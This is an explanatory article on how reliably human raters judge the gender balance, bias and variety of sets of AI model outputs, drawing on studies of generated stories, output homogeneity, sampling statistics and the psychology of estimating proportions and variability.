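# How Reliably Human Raters Judge the Balance, Bias and Variety of Sets of Model Outputs

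## What raters are asked when they judge a set of outputs

Developers of AI models that generate text or images rely on people, called raters or annotators, to judge the outputs. Raters usually look at one output and say how good it is, or compare two and say which is better. Developers use these ratings to measure and train models. Some properties of a model, though, can only be judged across many outputs, such as how often the doctors it depicts are women, whether its answers favor one side of a dispute, or whether its stories all have the same plot. How well people judge these properties is a question partly about AI and partly about how people perceive proportions and differences, which psychologists have long studied.

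Suppose someone asks a language model twenty times for a short story about a doctor, and it writes twenty good stories in which the doctor is always a man. A rater who scores a single story gives it full marks, and a rater who compares two picks the one with the better ending. Neither can record that it is odd for all twenty doctors to be men, because a male doctor is acceptable in any one story. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about pictures of a software engineer. Nobody has grounds to prefer a picture of a man to a picture of a woman, or the reverse, but people can reasonably prefer one group of pictures to another.

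The all-male set is an invented example, and models' stories about doctors have lately overrepresented women instead. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, collected 500 stories about doctors from each of four models then in wide use. The doctor was "she" in 50% of the stories from GPT-3.5-turbo and 84% of those from GPT-4, while US census data put women at 39% of doctors. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) also found a skew toward women in ten models and 106 occupations: at least 80% of the stories were about women for 35 occupations, and about men for only 5. All-male sets still occur. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), which used the old GPT-3.5, all ten stories about civil engineers in India were about men, while six of the ten about civil engineers in Germany were about women.

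### The properties, and a question for each

An output set is several outputs from one model, usually for the same prompt, that a rater sees together or in turn. A set-level question is about the whole set. Single-response feedback is a rating of one output or a choice between two outputs.

The simplest questions are about a share, which is the fraction of outputs with a given value of some attribute, such as gender, viewpoint or colour. An example with a right answer is "How many of these twenty doctors are women?"

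Balance is agreement between the shares in a set and a stated target, as in the question "How close is this set to half women and half men?" The question has to include the target, because a rater asked only "Is this set balanced?" could defend answering yes or no. GPT-3.5-turbo's 50%, for example, matches an equal split exactly but is eleven points above the census figure. Menz and colleagues deliberately left open what the right share would be. People usually call a model biased when its outputs in general miss the target in a consistent direction.

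Variety, which many sources call diversity, covers how many different kinds of output a set has, how evenly they occur and how much they differ from each other. A typical question is "Which of these two sets of stories is more varied?" The three criteria can conflict. One set of twenty stories might have ten plots, with eleven of the stories sharing a single plot, while another might have four plots with five stories each. It isn't obvious which set is more varied, or what makes two outputs different. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would gain something from seeing the other, so the same plot with new names is a repeat.

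A reader who sees only one output can't tell whether the set lacks variety. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four recent models using prompts as simple as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%, and 88.3% contained at least one of just eleven words.

Researchers have occasionally asked people to judge whole sets of outputs. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) showed annotators two sets of eight images and asked which was more diverse in a named attribute. Annotators could choose the left set, the right set, "equal" or "cannot tell". Other studies use a language model as the judge instead. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave GPT-4o two sets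 of ten responses and asked which was more diverse, with "equally diverse" as a third option.

### How single-response feedback trains a model

Human feedback is one of the main ways to get a fluent language model to do what users want. Commonly, several people see two responses to a prompt and say which is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of such choices, had three to five people score each pair and explain their scores in a sentence or two. It averaged the three scores closest to one another and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart.

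People cannot judge every response a model writes, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. It gives each response a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as r_A rises further above r_B. The developers then train the first model to produce responses that score higher, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on people's choices. It scores each response by how much more probable the response has become since training began.

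This procedure scores each response separately. Under the usual penalty, training that reaches its optimum multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If stories about male and female doctors earn the same score, a model that began with nineteen men to every woman keeps that ratio. If raters prefer the stories about men by a small amount d, the odds of a man grow by a factor of e^(d/β). That factor can be large when the penalty is weak. For example, when d is twice β, the odds grow more than sevenfold.

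Shares can therefore change during training without anyone having looked at them. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed the open model OLMo 3 through its training, using stories about fifteen occupations, including doctors. The odds that the model made its character a woman were 2.3 times those of the starting model after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.8 times after direct preference optimization, and 3.1 times after a last round of training on tasks with checkable answers. The margins of error for the three stages overlap, so the evidence for a rise over the starting model is stronger than the evidence for a rise from stage to stage. The text used for fine-tuning did not explain the shift, since it had only 7.7% more words for women than for men.

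Tests of finished models also rarely judge outputs as a set. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 papers that introduced benchmarks at two recent conferences and found that over 90% scored a model on a single or best output.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known recent evidence that model outputs are alike comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 responses from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind users make. It measured similarity by converting each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Identical texts score 1, and responses to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71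 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that a similarity score of 0.8 looks high only when compared with scores for responses to unrelated prompts. Two responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the study's main example, in which metaphors about time form two groups, rivers and weavers. In responses from 43 of the original models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, along with many rarer images.

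Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), which covers 23 open-weight models and 13 languages, includes some. Answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.857 when they came from one model, 0.750 when they came from different models, and 0.657 when they came from different people. There were only about three human answers per prompt, and comparing different models with different people is fairer than comparing one resampled model with several people. Different models' answers were still more similar than different people's, but the gap was less than half as large. On this evidence, repetition within a model looks well supported, and convergence between models looks real but more modest than the word "hivemind" suggests.

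The study also came with 31,250 human annotations, of which 18,750 are ratings of one response from 1 to 5 and 12,500 are choices between two responses. Twenty-five people judged each item. They answered the usual questions, either whether a response had high overall quality for the user's goal or which of two was better. Although the study was about sameness, none of them judged a set or how similar its responses were. They could hardly have noticed the repetition, because the researchers had sorted the responses to each request into fifteen groups of similar ones and drawn one from each group to give the raters a varied selection. This suited their purpose of studying disagreement about quality.

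### Five steps from the model to the answer

A set-level judgment passes through five steps, and something different can go wrong at each. Take a model that would make 30% of its doctors women if it wrote stories forever, and a rater who has to say how close twenty of its stories come to an even split. (The figures are invented.)

The twenty stories sampled from the model happen to contain four women, or 20%. The difference between that share and the model's underlying rate of 30% is sampling error, which is present before the rater reads any of the stories.

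The rater classifies each story. One of the four women is called Robin, and her story uses no pronouns for her, so the rater takes her for a man and counts three women. Such errors are more common for some attributes than for others. Menz and colleagues checked 1,000 automatic pronoun labels by hand and found them all correct. The automatic labels that Gadhia and colleagues used on longer narratives matched the stated gender 90.5% of the time. Deciding whether an essay favours one side of a dispute is presumably harder than labelling pronouns or gender.

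Next, the rater aggregates the twenty individual judgments into one overall impression. A rater who keeps a tally finds that three in twenty were women, while one who reads straight through may think it was about a quarter. That difference is aggregation error. Aggregation is harder when judging variety, because the rater has to compare outputs with each other, and twenty stories form 190 pairs.

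The rater then compares the impression with a standard. If the question names an even split, the standard is clear. Otherwise the rater has to supply one, perhaps the census figure, perhaps the doctors at the local clinic. Comparison error is the use of the wrong standard, or a misjudged distance from the right one. When the question is which of two sets is more varied, the other set is the standard, and it brings its own errors of classification and aggregation with it. (The complaint that Schaeffer and colleagues make about unrelated prompts is a complaint about this step, in a measurement that involved no raters at all.)

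Reporting error can occur in the last step, when the rater gives an answer. "Somewhat unbalanced" may mean a quarter to one person and a tenth to another, and some people choose "equal" whenever a decision would take effort.

Errors at different steps can cancel. The rater who misread Robin and then overestimated ended up at 25%, which is closer to the model's true 30% than the set's actual share was. An accurate final answer is therefore weak evidence that each step went well.

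### Noise and shared bias

Averaging many ratings reduces rater noise, which is error that varies from person to person or from trial to trial, but it doesn't remove errors that raters share. For *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), five people chose the more diverse of two sets of sentences. Their agreement was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A single answer from one such rater is weak evidence, but the majority answer of a large panel could still be informative.

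Shared bias is error that raters make in the same direction, so averaging their answers does not reduce it. Albuquerque and colleagues tested their questions on golden sets, which are output sets whose composition they knew in advance. One set had eight images of chairs that were meant to differ in material, but every annotator counted only three or four kinds. The prompts had apparently named materials such as metal, iron and aluminium, and the chairs looked much alike, so the answer key may be as much at fault as the annotators. Either way, adding more annotators would probably not have changed the result.

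Agreement between raters is a check on noise but not on shared bias, which can be detected only by having them judge a set of known composition. Dropping the items on which raters disagree, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, doesn't remove shared bias either. Raters who all see the same twenty stories also share the same sampling error, which only adding more stories, not more raters, can reduce.

Much of the psychology that bears on these steps comes from experiments in which people see dots, lines or coloured shapes for a fraction of a second, often too briefly to count them, whereas raters usually have time to count. The annotators in the study by Albuquerque and colleagues spent an average of 32 seconds on two sets of eight images, long enough to go through them one by one. Laboratory findings about quick impressions apply to raters only when haste, an attribute that is hard to define, or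 the length of the material keeps them from counting. Sets of texts are often long enough to have this effect. Twenty stories of about 640 words each, like those Hamilton and Mimno collected, total nearly 13,000 words and take most of an hour to read, and few raters will keep a tally throughout unless told to.

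## What a small set of outputs can show about a model

Even a rater who classifies and counts every story correctly is left with sampling error, and its likely size depends on the number of outputs. It can be calculated as for flips of a weighted coin if the outputs are independent draws from one prompt at fixed settings and nobody has selected among them. Jiang and colleagues did select among the outputs for their raters, so the calculation does not apply to their sets.

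### How far a share strays by chance

If a model makes the doctor a woman with probability p in each story, the share of women in sets of n stories averages p and varies from set to set with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), called the standard error. For a model that makes 30% of its doctors women, the standard error for sets of twenty stories is about 10 percentage points. A set with four women is not unusual, since 24% of sets would have four or fewer. Halving the standard error takes four times as many stories, because n is under a square root.

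Albuquerque and colleagues showed their annotators sets of eight outputs, and chance has a large effect on the balance of a set that small. A model that chooses men and women with equal probability can fill a set of eight in 256 equally likely ways, 70 of which have four of each. If the target is half and half, this model is exactly fair, but it produces an even split only 27% of the time. It produces a 5–3 split in either direction 44% of the time, and a 6–2 or more lopsided split 29% of the time.

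When a rater compares two sets of outputs, chance affects both sets. Suppose a rater sees eight outputs from the fair model and eight from a model that makes 70% of its doctors men, and has to say which set is closer to an even split. A rater who makes no mistakes will choose the fair model's set 54% of the time and the skewed model's set 21% of the time. The other 25% of the time, the two sets are equally far from even.

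Large skews show up quickly. At the 84% share of women that Menz and colleagues found for GPT-4, 88% of sets of eight would have six or more women, against 14% for a fair model. Small skews are much harder to detect. By a common standard, a test should wrongly flag a fair model at most 5% of the time and catch a skewed one at least 80% of the time. Telling 50% from 60% to that standard takes about 194 outputs. With that many, a fair model's share stays within 7 points of 50% in 95% of samples, while a 60% model's share goes above 57% in 80% of them. Comparing two models, one at 50% and one at 60%, takes about 388 outputs from each, because both shares are uncertain.

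Few people would read that many stories, although a program can classify them. *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that one response is a single random draw and can't show what a model tends to do. Three of its four demonstrations use 50 or 100 responses for each model or prompt compared. If half the responses share a feature, the standard error of that share is about 7 percentage points with 50 responses and 5 with 100. Samples of this size are enough to show that a small model consistently refuses a question when the user is rude, but not to settle whether one prompt produces a feature 10 points more often than another.

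### Kinds of output that never turn up

Rare kinds of output are often missing from a small set. If a kind makes up a share p of a model's outputs, a set of n outputs has probability (1 − p)^n of containing none of that kind. A plot that the model uses 5% of the time is missing from 60% of sets of ten stories, and it takes 59 stories to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

It's also possible to work backwards and ask how common a kind could be, given that it hasn't appeared in n outputs. The usual answer is the largest share at which n misses in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

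(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This estimate is slightly too high for small sets, as the last column shows.

| Outputs in the set | Standard error of a 50% share | Chance that a kind with a 5% share is missing | Largest plausible share of a kind never seen: 3/n (exact) |
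|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.7 points | 66% | 38% (31%) |
| 10 | 15.8 points | 60% | 30% (26%) |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 36% | 15% (14%) |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 8% | 6% (5.8%) |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.6% | 3% (3.0%) |

In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, all ten stories about Indian civil engineers made the engineer a man. A model that makes a quarter of such engineers women could also produce ten such stories by chance. The comparison with the ten German stories, six of which had women engineers, is better evidence. If the country made no difference, all six women would be in the same group of ten only about 1% of the time.

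Chance affects impressions of variety too. If a model uses twenty plots equally often, a set of ten of its stories will have eight different plots on average, and 93% of such sets will have at least one repeat. A rater who notices two stories with the same plot has learned very little about how many plots the model has. A set of fifty stories would have about eighteen different plots, so counting different plots is a fair way to compare models only if the sets are the same size.

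### Whether people allow for sample size

Tversky and Kahneman (1982), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, asked people at two professional meetings of psychologists to imagine that an experiment on twenty people had given a statistically significant result. They then asked how likely it was that ten more people, analysed separately, would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%. If the first result shows the true size of the effect, the right answer is a little under one half. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect even a small sample to closely resemble the population it came from. They called this belief the law of small numbers, a play on the law of large numbers, which applies only to large samples.

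In 1986 the psychologist Michael Oakes found that academic psychologists also read too much into significant results from larger samples. Part of the error in their evidence may therefore come from misunderstanding statistical significance and have little to do with sample size.

In the hospital problem, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1972 and worded without statistical jargon, about 45 babies are born each day in one hospital and about 15 in another. Participants had to say which hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the smaller hospital, because the share of boys varies more in small samples. The share exceeds 60% on about 15% of days in the smaller hospital, against 7% in the larger one. Over half of the participants said "about the same", and the others split evenly between the two hospitals. Dozens of later studies have repeated the finding.

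People do better on other versions of the problem. When Maya Bar-Hillel asked whether a hospital with 15 births a day or one with 5 would have more days on which every baby was a boy, over half chose the smaller hospital. Well and colleagues (1990) described two centers that measure the heights of 25 and 100 men a day. Only 8% of students knew that the smaller center would more often record an average above six feet, but 59% knew that the larger center's average would probably be closer to the national one. Many people therefore understand that larger samples are more accurate, but they seem to lack a sense of how often a small sample will be far from the true value, which a rater would need to judge a 6–2 set.

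More recent evidence on sets of about that size is fairly reassuring, though. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, paid people for accurate guesses about how often various results had occurred in a million computer-generated sets of coin flips. The participants were 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh and, in a second experiment, 308 undergraduates. For sets of ten flips, the undergraduates guessed on average that 16% had three heads or fewer and 16% had seven or more, when the correct figure is 17% for each. They somewhat overestimated how often an exact even split occurred, guessing 32% when the correct figure is 25%.

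For a thousand flips, people erred in the other direction, estimating that 53% of sets would have fewer than 488 or more than 512 heads, when only 43% do. A rater with the same intuitions would be about right to see seven men in ten outputs as unremarkable, but might also attribute a skew across hundreds of outputs to chance when chance is very unlikely to produce it.

The answers also depended heavily on the categories offered. The food court customers put the chance of exactly five heads at 20% when they had to divide 100% among all eleven possible results, and at 39% when asked only about five heads. When raters are asked how likely a fair model is to produce a given set, the answer format will probably shift their answers about as much as the bias itself does.

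### What people think chance looks like

Many people think a fair coin is more likely to land tails after several heads in a row, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. In experiments by Benjamin and colleagues, participants put the chance of another head after nine heads in a row at 32% to 37% on average. Probably fewer than half of them held the belief, but the opposite error was much rarer. A variation in the second experiment matters more for output sets, which often have no meaningful order. Participants learned that five flips from random places in a long series were all heads, and guessed how likely another randomly chosen flip was to be heads. They said 40% on average, about the same as for five heads in a row, so people evidently expect heads and tails to balance out even without a streak.

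The error also varies with the length of the sequences and how they are described. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare an all-heads sequence of coin flips with a specific mixed sequence of the same length. The two are equally likely, so the right answer is 50%, but the average estimate for all heads was 47.2% with two flips and 35.4% with six. The error was less common when the description drew attention to the individual flips on which the sequences differed, which suggests that people go wrong partly because the overall share of heads is conspicuous.

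The right answer to this puzzle doesn't apply to output sets, however. Any exact order of six flips is as likely as any other, but twenty orders have three heads and only one has six. A rater is therefore right to find six men in six stories more suspicious than three men and three women.

The fallacy could mislead raters when they read outputs one after another. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, found that the sequences people consider most random switch between the two outcomes about 60% of the time. A fair coin switches only half the time, so real chance looks too streaky. Twenty stories from an exactly fair model will include four or more doctors of the same gender in a row 77% of the time, and five or more in a row 46% of the time. A rater who has just read a fifth consecutive story about a man may well think something is wrong with the model.

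*The Production and Perception of Randomness*, Raymond Nickerson's 2002 review, cautions that experimenters studying how people produce and judge random sequences often left unclear what they meant by "random", and that a sequence alone can't prove what kind of process made it. Some of the mistakes they recorded may therefore be sensible answers to a vague question. The same may be true of apparent mistakes by raters asked whether a set of outputs "looks biased".

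Another reason to doubt that raters will be too quick to call a fair model biased is that experiments have mostly found people underconfident in the conclusions they draw from small samples. We would expect them to be overconfident if they assumed that small samples mirror their source. In an example that Ward Edwards gave in 1968, one urn holds 70% red chips and another 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, of which eight are red. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but the right answer is 97%. The answer is so high only because the two urns are so different. If the choice were between a fair model and one that makes 60% of its doctors men, eight men in twelve would raise the chance of the skewed model only from 50% to 64%. Raters usually don't know which alternatives to consider, and these experiments can't show which ones they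 would assume. It is reasonable to worry that raters will call fair models biased, but evidence from coins and urns doesn't establish that they will.

### Variability in small samples

Small samples also tend, by chance, to be less spread out than their source. The variance of n numbers around their own average averages (n − 1)/n times the variance of the population, so with seven items it is on average 14% too low. Likewise, if someone picks an output at random from a set of n, puts it back and picks again, the chance of getting two different kinds of output is on average (n − 1)/n of the chance across everything the model produces.

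People would have to correct for this, and in the five experiments reported in *On the Misperception of Variability* (Kareev, Arnon and Horwitz-Zeliger, 2002), they did not. In one, participants looked at 28 paper cylinders colored to different heights, then said which of two other groups was more like the first. One group was identical to it. When the other was less varied than the original, participants chose it by mistake more often than when it was more varied, as if they remembered the original as more uniform than it was. They had seen all 28 cylinders, so if they relied on a small sample, it must have been one they held in memory. *Good sampling, distorted views* (2005) gives the limits of working memory as one reason people rely on small samples.

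In another experiment, participants saw all 28 items from one group and a random seven from a second group with the same distribution. Most thought the second group was less varied. Konovalova and Le Mens (2018) point out in *Learning Variability from Experience* that nobody had recorded how varied each person's seven items were, so participants may have been describing what they saw or assuming that a bigger sample is more varied whatever it contains.

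Konovalova and Le Mens showed 303 people five numbers from one bag and fifty from another, without saying that both bags had the same distribution. When asked which bag had the larger variety of numbers, 70% favored the one that had supplied fifty. When a bonus depended on choosing the bag with the wider spread, 61% chose it. A third question, about which bag's numbers would be closer together, gave 53%, too close to half to mean much. For 57% of participants, the larger sample did have the higher variance. Among the rest, 58% still favored it on the variety question, but with only 130 people that could be chance. So part of the effect comes from people accurately judging the samples they saw, and it remains unclear whether sample size itself adds anything. The question about "variety" may have produced the biggest effect because fifty draws nearly always include more different numbers than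 five.

People's beliefs about a population don't simply mirror the sample they see. Konovalova and Le Mens also analyzed a Dutch survey about ten characteristics, such as income and number of friends. Respondents' social circles were less varied than the population in 92% of cases, but their beliefs about the population were less varied than it really was in only 61%. They may have corrected for their narrow circles, or simply known other things about the country. A rater new to a model has no such knowledge and will probably underestimate the model's variety after seeing eight of its outputs.

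### Describing a set and judging a model

Raters can answer "How many of these eight doctors are women?" by counting. To answer "Does this model favor men?" they have to make an inference about the model, and eight outputs seldom support a firm one. If six of the eight are men, the conventional 95% interval for the model's true share of men runs from 35% to 97%. A question such as "Is this biased?" leaves raters to decide whether it is about the set or the model. A rater who says yes to a set of six men and two women may be describing the set correctly or drawing a poor conclusion about the model, and researchers can't tell which from the answer alone.

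It makes sense for raters to describe the sets and for developers to draw conclusions about the model, by pooling counts from many sets and calculating the margin of error. Raters' mistakes add to that margin. When a property can't be counted, as with variety of style, developers can at least draw several new sets from each model and see whether the raters' judgment changes.

Training might help people who have to make the inference themselves. In *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker had 100 people with science or social science backgrounds practice judging whether two samples came from the same population. Their judgments improved, and 38% said they had learned to wait for larger samples. A rater with a fixed set of eight outputs can't wait for more, so the rating form would need to offer "too few to tell" as an answer.

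Some people will want sets that are more even than chance would make them. Someone who needs eight pictures of doctors for one poster, for example, may reasonably insist on four women and four men. A model that draws each picture independently will produce that split at most 27% of the time, which is the rate for a fair model. Only a system that plans the eight pictures together can do better. It is therefore reasonable to mark down a 5–3 set if people will use the pictures together, but not if the aim is to find out whether the model is fair.

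## Estimating a share from items in view

Raters rarely miscount the women in a set of eight pictures, but they often get the percentage wrong when they estimate it at a glance. People tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, whether they are judging faces or coloured dots.

### The log-odds model

In 2012 the psychologists Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney found that a formula with two adjustable numbers describes these errors well in a variety of tasks. The formula uses log-odds. A share p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% has odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

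Lo(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 90% has +2.2. The same change in share shifts the log-odds more near the ends of the scale. Going from 1% to 2% shifts them over seventeen times as far as going from 50% to 51%.

In the model, the log-odds of the share that people report are a weighted average of the true log-odds and the log-odds of a fixed share, p0:

Lo(reported) = γ·Lo(true) + (1 − γ)·Lo(p0)

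The weight γ (gamma) is the slope, or how much the reported share changes as the true share changes. If γ is 1, people report every share correctly. If γ is 0, they report p0 whatever they see. If γ is between 0 and 1, their reports fall between the true share and p0, and are correct only when the true share is p0. Slopes are usually below 1, but some experiments have found slopes above 1, which means that people exaggerated the distance from p0.

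Suppose γ = 0.6, p0 = 50% and 10% of the doctors in a set are women. The second term disappears because Lo(50%) is 0. Lo(10%) is −2.197, which multiplied by 0.6 gives −1.318. Converting back to a share gives 1/(1 + e^1.318), or about 21%, so the rater reports about twice the true share of women. The same rater would report the 90% who are men as 79%.

| True share | Report if γ = 0.8, p0 = 50% | Report if γ = 0.6, p0 = 50% | Report if γ = 0.8, p0 = 60% |
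|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 15% | 9% |
| 10% | 15% | 21% | 16% |
| 25% | 29% | 34% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 75% | 71% | 66% | 72% |
| 90% | 85% | 79% | 86% |

When p0 is 50%, a lopsided set always looks more even than it is. Moving p0 to 60% raises every reported share a little, so a set that is exactly half women seems to have slightly more women than men. The formula describes the errors but does not identify their cause, because quite different mental processes could produce the same curve.

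### How large the errors are

In *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, Ren, Wang and Zhang (2018) showed 64 students displays of 200 to 800 black and white dots for 1.5 seconds each. Half the students estimated the percentage of black dots, and the other half estimated the percentage of white dots. Each student made 693 estimates without being told the right answers. Sixteen of them saw all shares from 1% to 99% about equally often, and their median slope was 0.82. If p0 is 50%, a person with that slope reports a true 10% as 14%. Over the whole range, these sixteen students' reports were typically about 5 percentage points from the truth after random error was averaged out.

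One explanation is that people take in only some of the dots, realize at some level that their impression is uncertain, and compensate by moving their estimate towards a fixed value. Ren, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, looked for signs of this in the brain activity of 22 people. Participants watched orange and blue dots that changed every 150 milliseconds, usually for about six seconds, and then reported the share of one colour in the last display. If people sample the dots at random, their uncertainty about a share p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at an even split and zero when all the dots match. Participants' brain activity tracked p about 300 milliseconds after a display appeared and p(1 − p) about 100 milliseconds later, although nobody had asked them how sure they were. The relative strength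 of the two responses also correlated with how distorted each person's reports were. A correlation in 22 people is modest evidence, but it suggests the distortion could begin well before people choose a number.

Not everyone makes the usual error. Tokita and Hirota (2021), in *Numerosity Comparison, Estimation and Proportion Estimation Abilities May Predict Numeracy*, had Japanese adults estimate online what percentage of 202 or 302 dots were blue. They analysed the answers of 238 people and calculated each person's slope in ordinary percentages, so their slopes aren't values of γ. With 202 dots, 186 of the 238 had slopes below 1, and with 302 dots, 190 did. That leaves about one person in five whose reports did not show the usual compression. (Tokita and Hirota had already removed 50 people with unreliable data, some of whom had apparently reported the share of the wrong colour, a mistake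 that raters could easily make too.)

The average error was about 8 percentage points, roughly as much as the share in a set of twenty outputs typically varies by chance. The reliability of the task was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that a person's errors on some displays perfectly predict their errors on the others. Each person judged twenty displays, and by the usual formula, raising the reliability to 0.8 would take nearly sixty. A short test is therefore enough to show how a group of raters errs on average, but not to work out a correction for each rater.

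People with little time make many mistakes when naming the most common item, as they do when giving a percentage. In Cha (2025), *Categorical frequency judgments as effective ensemble judgments for object features*, 79 people saw nine faces for 0.6 seconds, some of them repeated, and then picked the most frequent face from three options. They were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A second group of 85 people did about as well with faces (64%) and slightly better with random blobs (69%). Individual differences were more consistent on this task, with a reliability of 0.77 for faces in the first group. People who did well also tended to do well at judging which of two groups contained more different faces, so the two skills probably overlap.

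### Carry-over between displays

Raters usually judge many sets in a row, and earlier sets can affect their later estimates. In the 2018 experiment by Ren and colleagues, one group of sixteen students saw mostly small shares, with about half of their displays between 1% and 10%. Another group saw mostly large shares. The median crossover point p0 was 59% in the first group and 39% in the second, so the group used to small shares gave higher estimates. With a slope of 0.8, the first group would report an evenly split display as 52% and the second as 48%.

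A third group saw mostly extreme shares, both small and large. Their estimates were typically about 7 points from the truth, compared with 5 points for students who saw all shares equally often. Each answer also moved slightly towards the one before it, especially when the two displays were similar. A previous answer of 90% instead of 50% would raise the next estimate by less than 2 points.

These shifts are small compared with the 8-point error in a typical single estimate, but adding raters won't necessarily average them out. If every rater first judges sets from a model that rarely depicts women, they will all tend to overestimate the share of women in the next set. Giving raters different mixtures of sets would make some of this bias vary between raters, so averaging could reduce it.

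### Twelve faces in half a second

Raters have to recognize people, expressions or objects, which are harder to classify than dots. Ueda (2022), in *Understanding Mood of the Crowd with Facial Expressions*, showed eighteen students at Kyoto University photographs of twelve different people for half a second. Some of the people looked happy and the others neutral, and the students had to say which expression was more common. In a separate session, angry faces replaced the happy ones. One, three, five, six, seven, nine or eleven of the twelve faces were emotional, and the students judged each mixture forty times per session.

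Ueda calculated the point of subjective equality, which is the share of emotional faces at which students said "more emotional" half the time. It was 52% for happy faces and 48% for angry ones, so the students had little overall bias. Ueda also calculated the just noticeable difference, which is how much further the share had to rise before students said "more emotional" 75% of the time. It was 24 percentage points for happy faces and 29 for angry ones. About nine in twelve faces therefore had to be emotional before students correctly said "more emotional" 75% of the time.

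This is very poor performance, no better than reporting the expression of one face picked at random, which would be right 75% of the time when nine of twelve faces are emotional. With a narrow majority of seven emotional faces in twelve, the fitted curves imply that students would be right less than 60% of the time.

Doubling the viewing time to one second helped only with angry faces, where the just noticeable difference fell from 29 to 22 points. For happy faces it barely changed, from 24 to 23. Splitting the faces into two groups of six, one on each side of the screen, made no reliable difference.

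The position of the faces strongly affected students' judgements. When Ueda placed the emotional faces in the middle of the grid, the point of subjective equality fell to between 27% and 29%, so three or four emotional faces out of twelve were enough for students to say half the time that emotional faces were more common. To test whether students could only take in the central part of the screen, Ueda shrank the photographs to a quarter of their area, which brought the whole grid closer to the centre of gaze. About four central faces were still enough, which suggests that the limit is on the number of faces rather than the area. When the emotional faces were in a corner, students rarely saw an emotional majority with five or fewer of them and usually did with nine or more, as we would expect if they judged mainly by the middle. Cropping out the hair and neck did not change the pattern.

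A final experiment tested 24 students' memory for coloured squares. Those who remembered more squares also judged the faces more precisely, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, so visual working memory may be part of the limit. Ueda notes that the students may have used all twelve faces but given the outer ones less weight, and that people given more than a second might look over the whole crowd, one part at a time.

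Thornton, Srismith and colleagues (2019), in *Other-race faces are given more weight than own-race faces*, gave forty people up to four seconds to judge whether most of the sixteen faces in a display were Asian or Caucasian, but shuffled the faces four times a second so that nobody could count them. The just noticeable difference averaged 3.1 faces (19% of the display) for Asian participants and 2.4 (15%) for Caucasian ones. These results are clearly better than those in Ueda's experiments, but the extra time may not be the reason, since race in full-colour photographs with hair is probably easier to recognize than a mild smile. With cropped grey faces and new participants, the averages were 2.7 and 4.0 faces respectively.

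### Why people overestimate small groups

Researchers disagree about why people overestimate the size of small groups. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) argue that people who are unsure of a proportion shift their estimate towards their prior expectation. These priors tend to be moderate, so people overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. Guay and colleagues tested this explanation on 100,170 estimates of the size of demographic groups in 22 countries. It accounted for much of the error, and did far better than explanations based on feelings about particular groups. People made the same errors about groups with no political meaning, such as Americans who own a washing machine.

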